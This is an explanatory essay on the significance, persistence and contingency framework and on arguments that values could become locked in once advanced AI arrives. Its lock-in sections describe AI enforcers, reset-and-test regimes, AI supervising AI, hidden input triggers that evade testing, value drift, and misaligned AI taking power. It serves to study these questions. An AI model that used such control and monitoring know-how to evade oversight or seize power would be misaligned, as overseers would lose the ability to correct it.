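# Significance, persistence and contingency of present values at the arrival of advanced AI

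## How significance, persistence and contingency are defined

The significance, persistence and contingency framework (the SPC framework) is a method for estimating how much an event matters over the very long run. Significance is how much value the result of the event adds per unit of time, persistence is how long the result lasts, and contingency is how much of that time the result would have been absent without the event. The philosopher William MacAskill introduced the framework to general readers in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book that argues for longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) worked out the mathematics in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, a technical report from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford.

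The method applies to anything that lasts for a time, from a headache to the survival of civilisation. One can use it to ask which of the values and institutions in place when advanced AI arrives matter most, which would last, and which could still turn out differently.

Many people now think that animal suffering matters morally, but they apply this view unevenly. Cruelty to a dog can cause public outrage, while billions of animals a year suffer and die in factory farms. If AI takes over most work in the coming decades, including much of the work of governments and companies, concern for animals could grow, weaken or disappear over that period. How much this change matters depends on how many animals there would be and how differently people or machines would treat them, on whether the new attitude would last ten years or ten million, and on whether the same change would have happened whatever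 anyone did beforehand.

People who study the far future disagree especially about persistence and contingency. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists several possibilities for that future. Evolution may drive intelligent life towards whatever reproduces fastest. Moral reflection may lead everyone to the same goal, wherever they start. The choices of intelligent beings may stay unpredictable forever. Or societies may become able to keep many of their features stable for millions of years, with early events deciding which of many possible forms they take. The persistence or contingency of concern for animals differs between these possibilities.

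### Some terms

The word "value" has two meanings here. In the formulas, it means worth, the quantity that increases as the world gets better. But "a value" is a commitment that guides choices, such as the conviction that animal suffering matters or that governments should answer to voters. People who hold a value act on it, and their actions make the world better or worse. In MacAskill and colleagues' framework, a feature of the world can contribute value in its own right or indirectly, by promoting something else, such as welfare. The contribution can also be negative, as it is for a cruel value, which does more harm the longer it lasts.

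An institution is a lasting arrangement of rules and roles, such as a parliament, a court or a treaty. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Finnveden and colleagues define it, is AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The AI transition is the period in which AI comes to do nearly all work at least as well as people, and society reorganises around it. A carrier is whatever takes a value through that period, such as people, laws, institutions or the trained dispositions of AI systems. A value can have several carriers at once, and it may survive in one after it has disappeared from the others.

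### The three factors in words

*What We Owe the Future* illustrates the three terms with the extinction of the glyptodonts, huge armoured relatives of the armadillo that lived in South America until about 12,000 years ago. Significance is how much worse the world is, at any one time, because they are gone. This includes the loss of the species itself, the loss to people who could have used the shells and meat, and the effect on ecosystems. Persistence is how long the absence lasts, which is probably until the end of the universe. Contingency is the extent to which the absence depends on a small number of specific actions. MacAskill guesses that the extinction's contingency was low, because if the hunters who killed the last glyptodonts had left them alone, some other group would probably have killed them later. The novel *Jane Eyre*, by contrast, is highly contingent, since nobody but Charlotte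 Brontë would ever have written it.

Sources define contingency in opposite ways. *Visualizations of the significance* (Jakob, 2022) defines it as the percentage of a state of affairs' duration that would have occurred anyway, whereas in the technical report it is the percentage that would not have occurred.

### The formulas

Call the feature of the world F and the originating event E. Let V be the total value that F contributes, and T the time for which F lasts, given that E happens. Let ΔV and ΔT be the changes that E makes to V and T, compared with the relevant alternative. MacAskill and colleagues then define:

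Sig = ΔV / ΔT

Per = T

Con = ΔT / T

In words, significance is the extra value divided by the extra time, persistence is the whole duration, and contingency is the extra time as a share of the whole. If F would not have existed at all without E, Con is 1. If E makes no difference to how long F lasts, Con is 0. Multiplying the three cancels ΔT and T and leaves the change in value:

ΔV = Sig × Per × Con

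The report gives an example with four periods, in which the value that F can contribute doubles each time.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if F is present | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Without the event | absent | present | present | absent |
| With the event | present | present | present | present |

If the event occurs, F lasts four periods, so Per = 4. Two of the four, the first and last, are due to the event, so Con = 2/4 = 1/2. Those two periods contribute 1 and 8, so Sig = (1 + 8)/2 = 9/2. The product is 9/2 × 4 × 1/2 = 9, which equals the sum of the two contributions.

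One could read F as concern for animals and the periods as centuries in which the number of animals under human or machine control keeps doubling. The event starts the concern a century earlier and extends it by a century, and eight ninths of the benefit comes from the added century at the end. Sig reflects this because it is calculated only over the added time. It therefore differs from the average value per period without the event (6/2) and with it (15/4), though either may be a rough approximation.

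Per × Con equals ΔT, so the estimate is the extra time multiplied by the value per unit of that time. Long persistence adds nothing by itself. If concern for animals will last a million years in any case, and a campaign makes it begin ten years sooner, then Per is a million years and Con is one in a hundred thousand, so the campaign adds only ten years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make extremely stable institutions technically possible, but that the future is not necessarily very contingent from where we stand, since most people might reach similar ideas about what is good after thinking for long enough.

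These definitions best suit an event whose main effect is to make F last longer. If a law doubles the protection animals receive without changing how long people go on protecting them, ΔT is zero and Sig is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. For small changes, the definitions can be written in terms of rates. If X is an adjustable quantity, such as a campaign's budget, Con becomes the proportional change in duration per unit of X, which economists would call a semi-elasticity.

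### When the outcome is uncertain

Nobody knows how long concern for animals will last. MacAskill and colleagues assume that the right rule under uncertainty is to maximise expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. One can work out ΔV in each possible outcome and then take the average. Or one can build the uncertainty into the factors, writing EV for the expected value that F contributes and ET for its expected duration:

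Sig = ΔEV / ΔET

Per = ET

Con = ΔET / ET

The product is then ΔEV, the change in expected value. Multiplying separate estimates of expected significance, persistence and contingency gives the wrong answer, because the average of a product is not usually the product of the averages. What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* contain the same warning, with the remark that the point is not hugely important for the book's purposes.

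This can matter for values at the AI transition because the factors may rise and fall together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two futures are equally likely. In one, values become fixed soon after the transition, and in the other they keep changing.

| | Sig | Per | Con | ΔV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values become fixed | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Values go on changing | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
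| Average | 5.5 | 505 | 0.55 | 5,000.5 |

Multiplying the three averages gives about 1,528, less than a third of the true figure of 5,000.5, because it ignores the fact that high significance, long persistence and high contingency all occur in the same future. The report's own definitions take this into account. ΔET is 500.5 and ET is 505, so Con is 0.99, even though the event accounts for only a tenth of the duration in one of the two equally likely futures, because long futures dominate the expected figures.

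The product of the averages can also be too high. Suppose that significance is 1 in two equally likely futures. In the first, reflection brings everyone to the same value, which lasts 1,000 periods, and the event only makes it arrive one period sooner. In the second, the value lasts ten periods and would have been absent from all ten without the event. The expected change in value is 5.5, but the product of the averages is about 253, some 46 times too high, because it combines the long persistence of the first future with the high contingency of the second. Similarly, thinking that concern for animals will probably last, and separately that it is probably contingent, leaves open whether it would be contingent in the futures where it lasts.

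### A version with probability as a fourth factor

In the basic definitions, even significance depends on what would have happened otherwise, because both ΔV and ΔT do. MacAskill and colleagues sketch an alternative in which only contingency depends on this. Significance becomes the plain average, Sig′ = V/T, and persistence is still T. Contingency becomes the share of the value, rather than of the time, that is due to the event, Con′ = ΔV/V. In the four-period example, Sig′ = 15/4, Per′ = 4 and Con′ = 9/15, and the product is again 9. The two versions agree whenever F contributes a constant amount per unit of time that the event does not alter. Con′ is harder to estimate because it includes changes in strength as well as in duration. However, the alternative can handle the law that doubles animals' protection without changing its duration.

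Under uncertainty the alternative can also take in Prob, the probability that F is present at all. Significance and persistence then describe F on the condition that it exists, and for a small change in X:

change in EV per unit of X = Sig′ × Per′ × Prob × Con′

Con′ is here the sum of the proportional changes in Sig′, Per′ and Prob. An early version of the report mistakenly left Prob out of the product, and Amane Watahiki pointed out the error. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate why probability is treated separately with the survival of civilisation past this millennium, since many people think that small changes in its probability are very valuable.

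A value going into the AI transition has much the same structure. Concern for animals, for example, may last a very long time if some carrier takes it through the transition, but otherwise it has no duration afterwards. An expected duration averages these two cases and describes neither. Suppose the value has a 20% chance of surviving and would then last a million years, adding one unit a year. Its expected contribution is 200,000 units. Raising the chance to 21% would add 10,000 units, or 5%. So would making the surviving value 5% stronger, or making it last 50,000 years longer. The three improvements are worth the same in this calculation but call for quite different work. The first requires getting the value into a carrier, the second improving what the value requires of people, and the third protecting it later on.

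A value is seldom wholly present or wholly absent. Concern for pets might survive while concern for farmed fish disappears, and assessing persistence then requires a decision about whether what remains counts as the same value. That decision affects how persistent and contingent the value appears. *Jane Eyre* is extremely contingent as that exact novel, but much less so as "a Victorian novel about a governess". Likewise, a detailed ethical code for the treatment of animals is less likely to survive intact than a general dislike of cruelty, and its survival would depend more on particular decisions.

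### Contingent on what?

Con is defined relative to an event and an alternative to that event, so the question "which of today's values is most contingent?" has no answer until both are specified.

The extinction of the glyptodonts shows how much contingency depends on the event it is measured against. If another band of hunters would have killed the last glyptodonts anyway, the extinction was hardly contingent on the band that did. It may have been highly contingent on people reaching South America. What We Owe The Future points out in its endnotes that most of the large animals that died out around then had already survived more than a dozen similar swings of climate. Some researchers still blame the climate, but if hunting was the main cause, the extinction has a contingency near 0 relative to the last band's hunting and near 1 relative to people's arrival in South America.

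At least three kinds of event are worth separating when assessing the contingency of concern for animals at the AI transition, including who leads in AI and what a developer writes in the document that sets out how its AI systems should behave. The contingency of the concern on who leads is the share of its later duration that would be missing if a different country or company had come first. This share could be small even if the concern's survival is very uncertain, because the possible leaders might treat animals much alike. A sentence about animals in the developer's document could matter greatly if the concern persists mainly through AI systems and nobody later revises the sentence, but it would matter little if the concern persists mainly through law and public opinion.

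The third is whether a movement exists, and the choice of event has already confused one dispute. In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review of the book, Plant (2023) argues that other people would have had ideas about animal rights even if Peter Singer had not written *Animal Liberation* in 1975, since many people tend to have such ideas at around the same time. Plant puts the contingency of this sort of change "on the order of decades". That is a reasonable estimate of contingency on one book, but a much weaker guide to contingency on the whole movement, because it relies on there being other people with the same ideas and no longer applies if they are all removed.

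Contingencies on different events do not add up to 1 either. If any one of ten campaigners would have been enough to produce a result, its contingency is 0 on each campaigner and 1 on all ten together. If two events are both necessary, the result has a contingency of 1 on each. Con therefore cannot be used to divide credit between events. A ranking of values by contingency has to use the same event for every value, and the order may change if a different event is used. For example, democracy could depend more than concern for animals does on who leads in AI, but less on what one developer writes.

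### The looser sense of the word

Historians and philosophers often use "contingent" more broadly. Moynihan (2026), in *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought*, explains contingency as the understanding that events can go otherwise, depending on chance or choice. Ereshefsky and Turner (2019), in *Historicity and explanation*, set out a distinction from the philosopher John Beatty that helps to place the SPC definition. An event is contingent upon an earlier one if it causally depends on it, and contingent per se if it might not have happened. For example, suppose that A can lead to B1 or B2, and B1 can lead to C1 or C2. If history runs through B1 to C1, then C1 is contingent upon B1. Both are also contingent per se, because B2 and C2 were real possibilities. If each fork is an even chance, C1 has a probability of 0.25 at the outset. If the chance of taking B1 drops to 0.2,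 the probability of C1 drops to 0.1.

Con measures how far something is "contingent upon" a specified earlier event, in units of time. The looser sense, "could easily have gone otherwise", is closer to "contingent per se". Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on whether actions today can have lasting effects, uses this looser sense. It defines an effect as persistently path-dependent if it could easily have failed to occur, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, and predictably changes the expected value of the future.

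An outcome can be contingent in one sense and hardly at all in the other. Suppose a group founds an animal movement through a string of lucky meetings, and another group would have founded much the same movement thirty years later. The founding might easily not have happened, but almost nothing depends on it in the long run. Now suppose a developer was practically certain to include a sentence about animals in its AI system's instructions, and no one else would ever have done so. The developer was very unlikely to leave the sentence out, but the outcome is highly contingent on it.

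A person deciding what to do also needs to know how much difference extra work would make, which Con does not measure. MacAskill and colleagues leave this to the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, which Holden Karnofsky proposed for comparing the problems one might work on. The three SPC factors help to estimate importance, which is the value of progress on a problem. Tractability and neglectedness are used to estimate how much progress an extra unit of work would produce.

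### Bringing a change forward or changing the course

Much of the argument about contingency concerns changes that would have happened anyway, only later. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord explains precisely why this matters by plotting the value of humanity at each moment, v, against time. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, and the value of an action is the area between the old curve and the new one.

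An advancement shifts the entire curve to the left, so that humanity reaches every later stage earlier by some time δt. If something outside human control sets the end date, such as the death of the sun, humanity skips a period of length δt at today's level, v₀, and gains one of the same length at the final level, vτ. The advancement is then worth about (vτ − v₀) × δt. This does not depend on the length of the future, τ, so an advancement of one year is worth no more in a future of a billion years than in one of a million, unless the longer future also ends at a higher level. If the end also comes δt earlier, as it might if some dangerous technology causes it, humanity only loses the skipped period, and the advancement is worth about −v₀ × δt.

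A gain raises the curve by a fixed amount δv at every later time and is worth τ × δv. An enhancement multiplies the curve's height by a constant factor γ and is worth (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ, where v̄ is the average height. Both values grow with the length of the future. Ord mentions that a permanent improvement in animal wellbeing would behave like a gain, provided the curve counts animals. He also mentions better moral understanding as a possible source of enhancements.

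Ord counts an improvement as a true gain only if it is permanent. An improvement that would have arrived later by default does not qualify, because the two curves meet again once the default catches up. Concern for animals that arrives thirty years early is worth thirty years of concern. If it would otherwise never have come, it is worth over 30,000 times as much in a million-year future, assuming its yearly value stays constant. Most scientific discoveries are not true gains, because somebody else would have made them later. The same is true of farming on a grand scale, since people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world. Ord is less sure about the phonetic alphabet, which appeared only once.

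Ord thinks this is a serious difficulty for many proposed enhancements, because they might happen eventually anyway. Preventing extinction easily avoids the difficulty because extinction is irreversible, and so does saving something irreplaceable from destruction. The changes to values most likely to avoid it are those made before a value lock-in, an event after which powerful actors will very probably hold only values from a much smaller range than seemed possible before.

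The SPC framework puts all of this on one scale. ΔT is small if a change would have happened thirty years later anyway, and large if it would never otherwise have happened. Ord's categories add the warning that an early start may also bring an early end. If concern for animals begins thirty years early and also fades thirty years early, because each wave of moral concern runs its course, then it lasts no longer than it otherwise would have, and ΔT is zero.

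### Limits

MacAskill and colleagues present the framework as a heuristic with a formal backing. They say that variations may suit some situations better, that in others the framework may capture only certain aspects of an event, and that a different framework will sometimes work better. They argue for using it because events may differ in long-run value by many orders of magnitude, in which case even rough estimates can be enough to distinguish them.

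The formula also needs some assumptions. The endnotes to What We Owe The Future recommend setting an end date for the universe, since otherwise some states of affairs would last forever and the arithmetic would break down. The version for uncertain outcomes uses expected value as the rule for choosing, and Hyde (2023), a critic of longtermism, disputes combining that rule with the SPC factors. V must also be a quantity that can be added up over time, as Ord's curve requires too. Ord accepts that such a method leaves out any part of morality unconnected with value, such as unbreakable rules. This affects some values more than others. For example, the formula can include democracy's results, but it leaves out the main point for someone who thinks that people have a right to govern themselves whatever the results.

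The limit most relevant to comparing values is that the contributions of different features may not add up. To judge an event as a whole, one would ideally list the features it affects, estimate ΔV for each, and sum the estimates. MacAskill and colleagues warn that it may often be hard to find a list for which this works. Concern for animals and concern for digital minds (AI systems or simulated brains that may have experiences or interests of their own) could both rest on a more general belief that any being able to suffer matters morally. Crediting each concern with the whole effect of that belief would count the effect twice. The effect of one value can also depend on another. Widespread concern for animals does little for them under a government that ignores public opinion, so its effect depends partly on whether democracy survives.

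## The case that values are open now and may soon be fixed

Values have changed throughout history, but AI could end most of this change. The values that powerful people or machines hold at that point could last for millions of years. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, makes the most detailed case for this possibility. It first appeared in 2022, and Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to very advanced AI, released it on its site in October 2023. MacAskill, who now works at Forethought, took the argument further in its August 2025 essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*.

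If this case is right, some values at the AI transition could be both very persistent and very contingent, which is unusual. A value that could easily have turned out differently can usually change again, so it tends not to last. A value that has lasted for thousands of years in many societies would probably have arisen even if history had gone differently. But if change stops, even a value that became dominant by accident could remain dominant.

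### What lock-in means

Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a certain time if it is notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction is one example. Another would be groups of settlers leaving for space in different directions, if this made it impossible ever to coordinate them all again.

In a global value lock-in, the uncertain feature is which values powerful actors will hold. The definition also includes a lock-in that ends before civilisation does, if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the future is.

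The uncertainty here is that of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but cannot predict the weather or the DNA of future people. Saying that an institution is 50% likely to be very stable therefore means that there is an even chance that this observer would expect it to last.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) instead describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation are almost impossible to change. MacAskill prefers the definition based on uncertainty, because a ruler may be able to change a society but never want to. Finnveden and colleagues admit that this definition does not distinguish a society that rashly fixes its current best guess about what is good from one that is unlikely to change its mind only because it has already thought for so long.

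A locked-in future can still contain plenty of change. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain), its system of government might later change beyond recognition. MacAskill thinks that which country became dominant could still matter, even in the very long run.

### Why values have kept changing

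An obvious objection is that almost nothing in history has stayed fixed. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill replies by comparing history to a spinning roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always ends up in one slot. Whether the comparison is apt depends on what caused past changes and whether those causes will continue.

Finnveden and colleagues discuss four causes of instability in states, one of which is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Foreign countries can also destabilize a state without intervening. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. A world government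 would avoid both sources of instability because there would be no foreign countries.

Leaders also die, and their successors may hold different views. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing, and longer lives alone would do little to make their values permanent.

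New technology changes values too. Farming brought large groups of people together and favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end once people had invented every major technology. It might end earlier if one coalition became so dominant that no invention could let a weaker group overtake it.

The fourth cause is rebellion, which often succeeds because soldiers or police join it or stand aside. A government whose soldiers and police were loyal AI systems would not have this weakness.

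The paper does not claim that its list is complete, but the list does show that past upheaval is weak evidence about a world where these causes are gone.

### How AGI could preserve a value

Suppose a future world government wants to keep a rule against cruelty to animals in force for a million years. Finnveden and colleagues describe what it would need, starting with a way to record exactly what the rule means.

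Written rules don't preserve enough of what their writers thought to settle questions they never considered. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about the moral problems that new technologies raise, and a written rule on cruelty might leave it unclear whether insects or simulated animals count. If whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer) becomes possible, a government could keep copies of the people who wrote the rule to answer such questions. Otherwise, it could keep an AI system that had discussed difficult cases with them at length.

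The record must also survive without errors. This is easier with digital information, because a computer can compare several copies of each bit and use the majority value. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with less storage. Computers can protect calculations similarly by running each step on several machines, and the total work for a calculation of w steps grows only in proportion to w × log(w). These methods assume that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a computer damages every bit at once. If the government keeps copies in many places and replaces any that it loses, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

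Somebody then has to enforce the rule. Human officials have desires of their own, such as survival and status, and each new generation may care less about the rule than the last. AGI could do their work instead. The government could test an AI system in many simulated emergencies before relying on it, and might be able to inspect its reasoning directly.

Such lock-in would require solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. Finnveden and colleagues think an easier version of the problem would be enough. Human-level systems would suffice, so nobody would need to control much more capable ones. A dominant government could ban rival systems, so its own could be slow and expensive. The AI systems' values would not need to match the founders' exactly either, since one handover to an AI system that mostly agrees with them might preserve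 more than imperfect handovers between many human generations. If people don't solve the alignment problem in time, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to rule the world, so ordinary human history would not resume in that case either.

Even a loyal system might change as it governs, because governing requires learning. If its goals are mixed in with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, new experiences could alter them. It might also come to understand the concepts in the rule differently and apply the same words to different things.

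To check for this, the government could start up an unchanged copy of the original mind whenever an important decision arose, tell it only what it needed to know and ask for a ruling. It could also give several copies the same evidence in different orders. If their answers depended on the order, something other than the rule would be influencing them. Less-informed copies could question better-informed ones and object if those seemed to have abandoned the rule. MacAskill compares the procedure to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution instead of asking the Supreme Court.

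For everyday work, the government could often reset its AI systems to a tested state, and have other AI systems supervise those that needed a long memory. Tests would still miss some dangers. An AI system might behave well except when it received an input that the testers could not produce, such as the factors of a very large number, which are hard to find but easy to recognise. Finnveden and colleagues suggest close supervision whenever such an input appears, and tools for examining the system's internal workings.

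A sufficiently fearful government could also stop anyone from considering arguments that might unsettle the rule. It could end philosophical inquiry, or even all technological progress. Even an incoherent value could then survive, because nobody would be free to discover that it was incoherent. Finnveden and colleagues warn that many of these methods would prevent good changes as well as bad ones, including changes that come from learning more about the world. They also note that constantly resetting and testing AI systems could seriously wrong those systems if they have morally important interests.

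Finally, the government must survive disasters and enemies. Natural disasters seem a minor threat. Ord estimated the chance that one would cause extinction or permanent collapse this century at about 1 in 10,000, and a civilisation run by AI would be harder to destroy than ours. For example, nuclear power could keep it running if dust from an asteroid impact blocked the sun for years.

People and other AI systems are more serious threats to a government, but one with uncontested military and economic power could produce as many loyal AI systems as it needed. Strikes would not harm it, because it would not depend on human workers. It could assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6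 to 300 each decade.

The authors doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a comparable military power or leaving for parts of space that the government did not control. People could still be free to change the government by voting. They are least sure about hacking, which might do worldwide damage if power were very centralised. Alien civilisations could also disrupt the arrangement, but probably not for billions of years.

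### Other ways for values to last

Values may become fixed even without a single world power. MacAskill writes in his Forethought essay that individual countries could use the same methods within their own borders, and that two countries could make a treaty permanent by building all their military and police AI systems to obey it. Each country would need a way to verify how the other's systems worked.

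MacAskill adds several mechanisms that work through people and other minds more than through institutions. The simplest is very long life, since advanced medicine might end ageing and digital minds would not age at all. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Values could also last without anyone living longer, if each generation designed the next. Most new minds will probably be AI systems, whose preferences their makers can choose, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator with such powers would not need to spy on the population, because everyone would sincerely support the regime. People in free societies could also end moral progress unintentionally, by designing their successors to share their morals. The physicist Max Planck suggested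 that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and moral progress may work the same way.

People may also become able to redesign themselves. A religious believer could choose to be certain forever, whatever the evidence, and social pressure might lead less zealous people to make their moral convictions unshakeable. Some preferences are self-preserving. For example, a person who wants to obey a certain teacher, and wants to keep wanting this, has no motive to change either desire.

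Concentrated power would remove the competition between countries and ideologies that has often forced change. MacAskill thinks a dictator would be unlikely to reflect or give up power, since dictators don't have to listen to anyone who disagrees with them. The people most likely to seize such power are also unusually likely to be cruel.

Values could also persist while power remained divided if defence became much easier than attack, because each group could then keep whatever it held at the start. This might apply especially to star systems, which are far apart. If the first to arrive could keep them, the groups with the most power when settlement began would control most resources from then on. The richest groups would have the same advantage if star systems were auctioned. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AI speeds up technology, because the sun gives off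 enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and every galaxy within reach.

Strong defence fixes who holds power but lets them change their values, whereas designing new minds to hold a value could preserve it through any number of changes of government. For example, concern for animals could survive the repeal of every animal welfare law if people had designed their successors to care about animals.

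Even so, competition between value systems might continue. *What We Owe the Future* describes a world in which no rival value systems are left to displace the dominant one. The economist Robin Hanson, who responded to the book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), had described space settlement much earlier as a process of continuing variation and selection.

### Extending a short hold on power

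Few people today are trying to fix the world's values for a million years, but it could happen without anyone aiming for it. MacAskill's Forethought essay calls one way this could happen "lock-in escape velocity". For example, the leaders of a world government might be very likely to stay in power for 10 years. If they use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those to secure another 40, and so on, they will stay in power for a very long time.

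Because each term is twice as long as the last, the government would have lasted 1.3 million years after 17 terms. If it had a 99% chance of surviving each term, its chance of surviving all 17 would be about 84%. A government that could only secure ten years at a time would need to survive 100,000 terms to last a million years, and with the same 99% chance each time it would almost certainly fail. The 84% figure assumes that the risk per year falls as fast as the terms lengthen, which nobody has shown.

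Extending stability gradually also makes lock-in easier to begin. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a group would not need to establish all of the stability at the start, have all of the technology, or even know which values it wanted to keep. It could first make society stable in other ways and become more confident about its values over hundreds of years, so there might never be a single moment when lock-in occurred.

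Both works argue that the AI transition would give people reasons to take the first step. AI could speed up technological and political change so much that a person would live through many upheavals in a few years. Leaders who only wanted to survive and keep their positions would then need to make society far more stable. Great wealth would make that stability affordable, and people who expected to live for centuries would gain more from it.

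MacAskill also argues from history that people with power often try to entrench their beliefs. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Such cases are good evidence that rulers will try to lock in their beliefs, but weaker evidence that they will succeed, since the Church later lost its religious monopoly in much of Europe.

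If short-term power can grow in this way, the decisive event may come long before the technology for lock-in exists. MacAskill suggests that the US Founders may turn out to be an example. They wrote liberal values into the Constitution, and these have survived in a modified but recognisable form for over 250 years while the United States gained power. If the country builds superintelligence first and then sets up AI-enforced institutions based on those values, the Founders will have steered the very long-term future in a direction they would have preferred.

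MacAskill presents this only as a possibility. Even if it happened, much the same values might have lasted without the Founders if another liberal country had led in AI instead. The Founders would have had a large effect only if, without them, the leading power would probably have had quite different values.

### How confident the authors are

Finnveden and colleagues mostly discuss whether lock-in is feasible, and do not estimate its likelihood. They are especially confident that people with AGI could build a civilisation that stayed stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology to do so. They put the probability that a trillion-year society is feasible at 20% or more, and consider it more likely than not if alien civilisations do not interfere. They think their arguments about storing information and defeating rivals are solid. They are less sure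 about aligning AI systems and preventing drift, where they know of no convincing objection but cannot rule out every source of change.

They do give one general reason to expect lock-in eventually. If there is some fixed chance each year of entering a state that nobody will leave, a civilisation that lasts long enough will almost certainly enter one. With a chance of 0.1% a year, for example, the probability would be 63% after 1,000 years and over 99% after 5,000. But this is not a reason to expect lock-in at the AI transition in particular.

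In August 2025, MacAskill estimated in a Forethought essay that the expected variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. A fall of that size could reflect a one in three chance that events this century settle the future's value completely and a two in three chance that they settle nothing, but many partial changes could also produce it. MacAskill attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI systems taking power from humans.

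The estimate depends on AI arriving soon. At the time, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045, on one definition, and 90% by 2100. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of the essay, MacAskill put the chance at over one in three that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up the development of better AI, would start within ten years.

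MacAskill has continued to argue for the view in 2026. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, from January, he wrote that decisions during the transition "could set the course of the future indefinitely". But in an interview recorded in February by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he suggested that one route to lock-in had become less certain. People once imagined that AI might go from far below human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could react, which would have given one group overwhelming power. MacAskill now considers extreme concentration of power less inevitable, because AI has already spent years near human level in many respects and other companies and governments can see what is coming. He said that his colleagues still gave a massive leap perhaps a 10% to 20% chance, but that their best guess was more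 like five years of progress in one year.

### A small change in a small chance

Even a low probability of lock-in can dominate an estimate of long-run importance. Suppose a value will last 100 years, or a million if it becomes locked in, and some event raises the chance of lock-in from 0.099 to 0.1.

| | Chance of lasting a million years | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|
| Without the event | 0.099 | 0.901 × 100 + 0.099 × 1,000,000 ≈ 99,090 years |
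| With the event | 0.1 | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,090 years |

The expected duration given the event (ET) is 100,090 years. The event adds about 1,000 of those years (ΔET), so its contingency (Con) is about 1%.

A second value, with no chance of lock-in, lasts 100 years if a particular event happens and 50 years if it doesn't, so its Con is 50%. By contingency alone, it seems 50 times as important as the first value, but the event adds only 50 years to it. If both values do the same amount of good each year, the event that affects the first is worth about 20 times as much.

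An event would add 50 years to the first value if it raised the chance of lock-in by only 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. Nobody can estimate the effect of a speech or a law on the distant future that precisely, and an error of this size could reverse the ranking. The ranking also depends on how long the lock-in lasts. If it lasted 10,000 years instead of a million, the same event would add only about ten years, and the second value would be larger. The two values are equal when the lock-in lasts about 50,000 years.

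### Stability without contingency

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that the future is contingent. They point out that reflection might lead most people to similar values, and that perhaps almost nobody would choose to set up an institution whose goal they could not later change.

Evidence about error correction or loyal AI systems can support the claim of persistence but not the claim of contingency, which needs other evidence, such as the history of moral change.

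A further difficulty is that a 10% chance can mean either that the outcome is open and depends on what people do, or that it is almost settled but we do not know which way. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (January 2026) describes a model of this problem for the chance that humanity flourishes. With the numbers it uses, allowing for the possibility that the outcome is almost settled makes work on flourishing look about half as promising.

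More extreme assumptions would have a larger effect. Suppose an event raises the odds of lock-in (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) by 1%. If the chance starts at 10%, the event increases it by about 0.0009, which adds about 900 years to the first value's expected duration. Now suppose there is a 90% probability that the true chance is 0.1% and a 10% probability that it is 99.1%. The average is still 10%, but the same event adds only about 18 years, because it can hardly change an outcome that is nearly certain either way. That is less than the 50 years that the second value gains with no chance of lock-in.

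### Preserving a way of changing values

A society could preserve a procedure for revising its values instead of fixing them or leaving everything open. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. MacAskill likewise says that what persists may include a recipe for how values should change.

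This affects how the SPC framework applies. If a locked-in democracy lets voters decide how to treat animals, the procedure may last a million years while any policy on animals lasts only until voters change their minds. The procedure is then very persistent, but its significance depends on the decisions it leads to. Concern for animals might be more secure as part of the procedure itself, such as a constitutional right, but a mistake in that right would also be hard to correct.

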